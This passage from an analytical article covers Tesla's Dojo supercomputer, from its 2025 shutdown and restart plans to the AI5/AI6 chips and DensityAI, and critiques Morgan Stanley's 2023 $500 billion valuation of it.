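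About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Musk had ordered Dojo closed and that Bannon was leaving. In TTNews' version, *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort*, people familiar with the matter said that about 20 workers had recently joined a new company, DensityAI. Venkataramanan had founded it with Bill Chang, Dojo's former system engineer, and Ben Floering, another former Tesla employee. Tesla moved the rest of the team to other data-centre projects and planned to rely more on Nvidia and AMD for computing.

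Musk confirmed the change on X, saying it made no sense for Tesla to divide its resources between two quite different chips. He said AI5, AI6 and their successors would be "excellent for inference and at least pretty good for training". He also called Dojo 2 "an evolutionary dead end", meaning that further work on it would not lead to the chips Tesla now expected to use.

One account of the closure is that Tesla lost the people it needed, and the other is that it chose a single chip design.

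The loss of staff was serious because Dojo's packaging, power supply, cooling and compiler all depended on one another, and engineers who understood how they fitted together would be hard to replace. The departures also help to explain why Tesla abandoned Dojo 2 so abruptly, within weeks of giving investors a date for it. However, the public reports do not give dates for the individual resignations, and some engineers may have left because they could already see that Tesla was losing interest in a separate training chip.

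The case for convergence is better documented. Musk raised it publicly before Bloomberg reported the departures, and the Samsung contract committed Tesla to AI6 whatever happened to Dojo. Convergence also makes economic sense, because Tesla can spread the design cost of AI6 over cars, robots and data centres. Cortex was already training Tesla's networks, so the company could stop Dojo without stopping work on FSD. Convergence is therefore the more convincing reason for ending the project, though the departures probably affected the timing.

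Both accounts are compatible with technical disappointment. Tesla had added extra chips and boards to ease Dojo's data and memory limits. The chip-industry site xpu.pub (2025) left open whether these additions were a kludge, a hack or groundbreaking engineering. If the rumour about Dojo 2 was true, Tesla's engineers had not solved these problems by late 2023.

### What the $238 million covers

Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the third quarter records $238 million of expenses for "supercomputer assets, contract terminations and employee terminations", which Tesla attributed to the "convergence of AI chip design efforts". The filing does not mention Dojo by name, but the timing and description fit the decision to stop the project. The charge equalled about 15% of Tesla's operating income for the quarter.

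The $238 million is only part of what Dojo cost. Companies normally record research spending as an expense when it happens, so the salaries of the engineers who designed the D1 had appeared in Tesla's accounts years earlier. Depreciation would also have reduced the recorded value of the machines. Tesla did not say how much of the $238 million was for equipment, suppliers or staff.

The charge gives a rough check on how much hardware Tesla bought. Suppose Tesla had spent $1 billion on equipment at the start of 2024 and was spreading the cost evenly over five years. By August 2025 the equipment would still have been worth nearly $700 million in its accounts, almost three times the charge. Either much of the promised billion went on research, or Tesla spent less than it promised, or it found other uses for some of the equipment. The daily.dev summary of TechCrunch's article mentions an investment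 of $314 million but does not specify what that bought.

### Restarting for space

Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla would resume work on Dojo 3, now that AI5's design was in good shape. The stated purpose was computing in space. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk restarts Dojo3 space supercomputer project*, the machine would use AI5, AI6 or AI7 chips, with a new generation planned every nine months. The site described one AI5 as comparable to an Nvidia chip of the H100's generation, and two as comparable to the next generation, Blackwell. The restart was consistent with the reasons for the shutdown, because Tesla would still have one family of chips for everything.

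A computer in orbit can draw solar power almost continuously, but it has no air or water to carry its heat away and must radiate all of it. A 15-kilowatt Dojo tile, about 20 centimetres across, would need about 12 square metres of flat radiator at 60 °C, even with both faces radiating and no sunlight falling on them. The tile's electronics would also need to tolerate radiation. Tesla set out in 2019 to train FSD faster on the ground, so restarting Dojo for use in orbit means solving a different problem.

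Tesla's November 2026 roadmap seems to change the plan again. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* reports that D3, the chip for Dojo 3, will abandon the SRAM-centred design for several chiplets (small chips combined in one package) with stacked HBM. Tesla plans to place some of the chiplets side by side and stack others, according to ServerNews' Russian report *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026). Putting HBM in the same package as the processor would ease the first Dojo's memory limits and make D3 much more like an Nvidia GPU.

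If D3 is a separate design from AI6, Tesla is again developing two kinds of chip, which Musk said in August 2025 made no sense. The two could share some chiplets, which would preserve part of the saving, but Tesla has not said whether they will. It also has not disclosed D3's computing performance, memory capacity, manufacturing process or release date, so nobody can yet compare the chip with Nvidia's on speed or cost. D3's purpose is somewhat unclear too. ServerNews understood one of the listed goals as saving floor space, but also expected at least some versions to withstand radiation.

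### AI5 and AI6

AI5 is much closer. Tesla plans to begin volume production in April 2027, so its training clusters are unlikely to receive large numbers before then. On 22 November 2026 Musk named those clusters and Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots as the first places AI5 would go, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw*. Cars will keep the present AI4 for now. Earlier in the autumn they were due to get another chip, AI4.5, but The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Musk has since cancelled it.

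Tesla's performance claims for AI5 depend on what it counts. In the November roadmap, Tesla promised 40 times the performance of AI4. Musk has explained the figure as eight times the raw computing power, multiplied by a fivefold gain from optimizing the chip for Tesla's software. More recently he put the raw gain at about ten times and the overall gain at up to fifty, depending on the task. A gain that comes from tuning a chip to run finished driving networks may not carry over to training, so the raw gain is the better guide to training performance. Power consumption is also uncertain. *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), a Chinese account of the roadmap from 凤凰网, gives a range of 250 to 800 watts, depending on the use.

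On the roadmap, AI6, which Tesla now calls SI6, has 80 times the computing performance of AI4 but only nine times the memory, so it would have about a ninth as much memory per unit of computing power. Tom's Hardware assumes that AI4 has 16 GB, which would give AI6 144 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for the parameters and running averages of a nine-billion-parameter network, before counting activations. This is ample for a network that must fit in a car, but large training jobs would still have to divide their data among many chips. AI6 is not due until 2029 or 2030, and Nvidia is already shipping its Rubin GPUs, whose performance is in the range that Tom's Hardware estimates for AI6.

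### DensityAI

The team that left Tesla has continued to recruit from it. In July 2026 Shishuang Sun, Tesla's senior director of AI hardware design, joined DensityAI to work on packaging and system hardware. At Tesla he had worked on chip packaging, power modules that feed current in vertically, circuit boards and cooling (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI*). These were the hardest parts of the training tile to build, and D3 will need several of the same skills. Sun had stayed through the shutdown and left six months after the restart.

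The Information's *Startup Founded by ex-Tesla Dojo Leaders Nears $10 Billion Valuation* reported in September 2026 that DensityAI was in advanced talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. The company's managers told prospective investors that Amazon Web Services had agreed to buy its chips if they met performance targets, according to 东方财富网's *AI芯片初创企业DensityAI正进入融资谈判后期 投后估值接近100亿美元* (2026).

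## How did Morgan Stanley arrive at $500 billion, and did the argument hold?

In September 2023, analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley wrote that Dojo could add up to $500 billion to Tesla's value, far more than the $10 billion valuation that DensityAI was nearing in 2026.

A team led by Adam Jonas made the estimate in a note to clients on Sunday 10 September, two months after Tesla announced the start of production. Vishnoi (2023), in *Tesla’s market value could surge by $500 billion*, reported that the team raised its price target for Tesla's shares from $250 to $400, when the analyst average was $268. The team also raised its rating from "equal-weight" to "overweight", meaning it now expected the shares to outperform those of similar companies. Jonas had lowered the rating only that June. The team compared Dojo with Amazon Web Services, the cloud business that took Amazon well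 beyond retailing, and wrote of "an asymmetric advantage" in a market potentially worth $10 trillion.

### Valuing a company as the sum of its businesses

A price target is an analyst's estimate of what one share will be worth at a later date, here 12 to 18 months ahead. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Enterprise value is market value plus debt minus cash, or roughly the cost of buying the whole business and paying off its lenders. Jonas's $500 billion was an increase in enterprise value. Higher hopes for Dojo would not change Tesla's existing cash or debt, so they would raise its market value by the same amount.

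Tesla's cars, batteries and software have very different prospects, and Electrek reported that the note broke the new target down by business unit. In this kind of valuation, an analyst forecasts each business's profits, converts them to present value, adds up the results and divides by the number of shares. The conversion greatly reduces the value of distant profits. If investors require a return of 9% a year, an illustrative rate, $100 received in 2040 is worth $23 in 2023.

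Jonas expected Dojo to add the most value in network services, the software and services Tesla sells to drivers after they buy a car. BusinessLIVE's *Tesla shares jump on upbeat outlook for supercomputer Dojo*, a Reuters story, reports that he raised his forecast for the unit's 2040 revenue from $157 billion to $335 billion. He expected the unit to provide more than 60% of Tesla's core earnings by then. The higher forecast came mainly from licensing to other companies' fleets and higher monthly revenue per user.

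These forecasts could support a figure in the hundreds of billions, if they came true. Suppose half of the extra $178 billion in revenue were profit, and investors in 2040 valued the business at 15 times its profit. The increase would be worth about $1.3 trillion in 2040, or $308 billion in 2023 when discounted at the same 9%. Extra profits before 2040 would add to that.

The forecasts were very ambitious. At $200 a month per car, Tesla would have needed subscriptions on 140 million cars to bring in $335 billion a year, and it had built only about five million cars in its entire history. Even at $400 a month, it would have needed 70 million. Tesla would almost certainly have had to sell its software to other carmakers on a huge scale.

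### Why Bloomberg reported $500 billion and Reuters nearly $600 billion

Bloomberg repeated the note's own figure. Reuters subtracted Tesla's market value at the time, $789 billion, from the $1.39 trillion that Morgan Stanley expected at a share price of $400. The old target of $250 was close to the market price of $248.50, so the two methods should have given similar answers. They differ because Reuters' two market values imply different numbers of shares.

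| Calculation | Number of shares | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Target rises from $250 to $400 | 3.175 billion | $476 billion |
| Target rises from $250 to $400 | 3.475 billion | $521 billion |
| Market value rises from $789 billion to $1.39 trillion | 3.175 billion before, 3.475 billion after | $601 billion |

The larger share count probably includes shares that Musk and Tesla's employees could still obtain through stock options. At $400 each, the additional 300 million shares account for $120 billion of Reuters' total and are unrelated to Dojo. Someone who bought a share at $248.50 and sold it at $400 would have gained 61%, while Tesla's market value rises 76% in Reuters' figures. The $500 billion figure therefore better reflects what Jonas's team was claiming.

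### Which parts of the argument needed Tesla's own chip?

The team reasoned that Dojo would make training cheaper and faster, so FSD would improve sooner and Tesla would earn more from robotaxis and from licensing its software. They added that outside customers might also pay to use Dojo. Jonas suggested that a system able to help cars "see" and "react" could serve any camera-equipped device that has to make decisions in real time.

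Cheaper training was the step that most clearly depended on Tesla's own chip, but Wccftech reported that Jonas put the savings at only around $6.5 billion, or 1.3% of the $500 billion. He had measured them against Nvidia's A100. Tesla was by then starting up a $300 million cluster of 10,000 H100s, each with about three times the peak speed of an A100. The cluster had the peak performance of nine ExaPODs. The savings would probably have been smaller if measured against H100s.

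Nearly all of the $500 billion therefore had to come from extra revenue, because getting to market earlier would not have added enough. At 9% a year, bringing a business forward by two years makes it worth 19% more, so Tesla would have needed a business already worth $2.7 trillion to gain $500 billion this way. The whole company was worth less than a third of that. When Jonas doubled his forecast for 2040, he assumed that Dojo would make the business larger as well as bring it forward.

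That would require a lead that rivals could not close by buying more GPUs, so Dojo, built on Tesla's own chip, would have had to stay well ahead of Nvidia through many generations of hardware. The investor Gene Munster, quoted in a longer version of the Bloomberg story on Advisor Perspectives, pointed out that Nvidia had spent $7 billion on research and development in 2022. He considered Tesla's plan to spend more than $1 billion on a single product aggressive, and a sign of Musk's urgency. By that comparison, Nvidia could also spend far more than Tesla on staying ahead.

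Faster improvement in FSD needed only more computing power, from any supplier. Tesla got it from Nvidia, and by April 2024 Musk said that training capacity was no longer holding the company back. Computing power was evidently not the only obstacle, since Tesla did not launch its first robotaxi service, in Austin, Texas, until June 2025. A month later the service had covered just 7,000 driverless miles, according to Fortune (2025), about as far as seven ordinary American cars travel in a month.

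Who made the training chips mattered even less for revenue from robotaxis and licensing, which depended on whether the software was safe enough, whether regulators allowed it, and how many competitors offered something similar. Ivana Delevska, chief investment officer at Spear Invest, told Bloomberg that she did not see autonomy as "a winner-takes-all market". Bloomberg New Energy Finance, a research group, estimated that robotaxis would not exceed 1% of the distance travelled by passenger vehicles until 2039, only a year before the target date of Jonas's forecast.

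Renting out Dojo did need a distinctive machine, since without one Tesla would have been another company renting out Nvidia GPUs. But the comparison with Amazon was weak, because Amazon's customers can run ordinary software on its computers, whereas Dojo's customers would have had to adapt their networks to an unusual compiler and very little memory. The revenue would also have been small. At $3 an hour for the equivalent of one H100, a price chosen for illustration, all seven ExaPODs that Tesla once planned would have earned about $200 million a year if customers had rented them around the clock, which would have left none of that capacity for FSD.

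### An $80 billion day

Tesla's shares rose 10% on the Monday after the note, their best day since January. The rise added nearly $80 billion to the company's market value, as Bloomberg reported in *Tesla Got an $80 Billion Boost From Analyst Call* (2023). The share price, at more than $270, was already above analysts' average target.

The gain was about 16% of the $500 billion. If Dojo would bring Tesla either the full amount or nothing, the gain implies that investors had become 16 percentage points more confident of success. Even that probably overstates the effect of the argument about Dojo. Electrek cited a looming strike at Tesla's American competitors as another possible cause. Some investors may also have bought because they expected the upgrade to attract other buyers, whatever they thought of the chip.

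Many were unconvinced. Jerry Braakman of First American Trust, which owned Tesla shares, agreed that Dojo or the self-driving technology could be worth $500 billion if it worked, but he called that a big "if". Delevska argued that Tesla's share price already included a lot of value for autonomy, because no other carmaker was worth anything like $800 billion. Jonas told clients that their response had "skewed towards push-back", and he accepted that Tesla would be significantly overvalued if it only made and sold cars.

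Bloomberg also noted that Jonas had made a similar call before. In August 2015 he raised his target by 66% because he expected Tesla to start an on-demand transport service that would compete with Uber and Lyft. He forecast fully self-driving taxis by around 2025, but by mid-2019 he had cut his estimate for that business by about 82%. His date proved more accurate than Bloomberg's account suggested, since the Austin service began in 2025, but the business was far smaller than the one investors had paid for ten years earlier.

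Morgan Stanley was also one of Musk's main advisers, including on his $44 billion takeover of Twitter, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with him. Wccftech suggested that the note might be "an orchestrated stock pump", but based this on the optimism of the note's assumptions. Jonas had downgraded Tesla in June despite the bank's relationship with Musk, which is some evidence against the charge.

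### The case for the note

Jonas's team wrote that Dojo *could* add *up to* $500 billion. Later accounts often dropped the qualification. In 2025, for example, The Express Tribune reported that the analysts had "valued the Dojo supercomputer at $500 billion". A small chance of a very large gain can justify the spending. A one-in-ten chance of adding $500 billion would be worth $50 billion, fifty times the $1 billion that Tesla planned to spend. Musk defended the project on similar grounds when he called it a "long shot".

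Others shared Jonas's view of the robotaxi market, though not his view of the chip. Tom Narayan of RBC Capital Markets attributed about $210 of his $305 price target to robotaxis, and Ark Investment Management attributed more than two-thirds of its $2,000 estimate for 2027 to the same business. Seth Goldstein, an analyst at Morningstar, made a more modest case for Dojo. He thought it would let Tesla update its software more quickly and sell more subscriptions, but he warned that Tesla usually missed Musk's original dates.

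The note's price target undermines this defence. Bloomberg described $400 as Morgan Stanley's base case, meaning the outcome it considered most likely. The $150 increase in the target was worth $476 billion to $521 billion across all shares, so the team had added roughly all of its "up to" figure to its central estimate. If it had given Dojo a 50% chance of success, the same reasoning would have supported a target of about $325.

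Tesla's shares reached $400 in December 2024, within the 12 to 18 months. The rally followed the US presidential election, in which Musk had backed the winner, so it is weak support for the argument about Dojo. The shares then fell, hitting a low on 8 April 2025. Figures Khan gave on the investment site Barchart that August imply that the low was below about $230, less than the shares had cost before the note.

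### What the share price showed when Dojo closed

According to The Express Tribune, Morgan Stanley was still calling Dojo "the key accelerant at the intersection of hardware and software" on 4 August 2025. Bloomberg broke the news of Dojo's closure three days later. By the following Monday, according to Khan, Jonas was calling the decision constructive because it would lower Tesla's AI costs and could allow closer work with xAI. He also said GPUs had become easier to obtain, which made relying on outside suppliers more practical. His price target was $410, $10 higher than the one he had justified with Dojo.

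These statements are consistent if the value always lay in self-driving software and Dojo was only one way to develop it. In that case, though, the 2023 note credited Dojo with profits that Tesla could pursue using other companies' computers.

Investors also seemed untroubled, though the share price is weak evidence of this. TipRanks' *Tesla’s Musk Says ‘All Effort Is Focused on AI5/AI6 Chips’* reported that the shares gained 2.3% on 8 August. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported a rise of more than 3.5% at one point and concluded that the markets approved. TipRanks' *Tesla Stock (TSLA) Tumbles as it Bins Dojo AI Plans* had blamed the same news for a fall. Tesla's shares often move by 2% or 3% in a day, and financial writers can usually find a reason for a move in either direction.

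Tesla's share price rules out the possibility that investors were still counting on $500 billion that only Dojo could deliver. Tesla was worth a little over $1 trillion when Dojo closed, so if they had been, the closure should have wiped out nearly half of the company's value.

The price does not rule out that investors gave Dojo some value. A 5% chance of $500 billion would be worth $25 billion, about the same as that Friday's gain, so other price movements that day could easily have hidden its loss. Investors also learned at the same time that Tesla would save money and that AI6 would take over some of Dojo's work, which may have offset the bad news. The price in August 2025 also doesn't show what investors believed in September 2023. They could have given Dojo a substantial value then and gradually removed it as Venkataramanan left, Musk lowered expectations and Tesla bought more GPUs.

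### Morgan Stanley's view in 2026

Andrew Percoco now covers Tesla for Morgan Stanley, and robotaxis remain central to the bank's valuation. In mid-October 2026 they accounted for $120 of its $400 share price target, or 30%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *大摩：Robotaxi贡献特斯拉(TSLA.US)目标价120美元/股 Roadster凸显与SpaceX技术协同潜力* (2026). At the larger of the two share counts from 2023, the bank was attributing about $417 billion to robotaxis more than a year after Tesla abandoned the computer that was supposed to make self-driving possible.

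Percoco raised the target to $410 later that month but kept a "hold" rating, less favourable than Jonas's in 2023. 金融界's *大摩看好特斯拉(TSLA.US)自动驾驶业务加速扩张 上调目标价至410美元* (2026) lists the three developments he considered most important: a rapid increase in robotaxi mileage, more paying FSD users and better margins in energy storage. On 4 December the bank moved its target again, to $440, as EconoTimes reported in *Morgan Stanley Moves Tesla and Lucid Targets in Opposite Directions* (2026).

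Most of this value still depends on profits that Tesla has not yet earned. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of $718 million on revenue of $28 billion. If it earned that much every quarter, a share price of $410 would value the company at about 500 times its annual operating profit, using the same 2023 share count.
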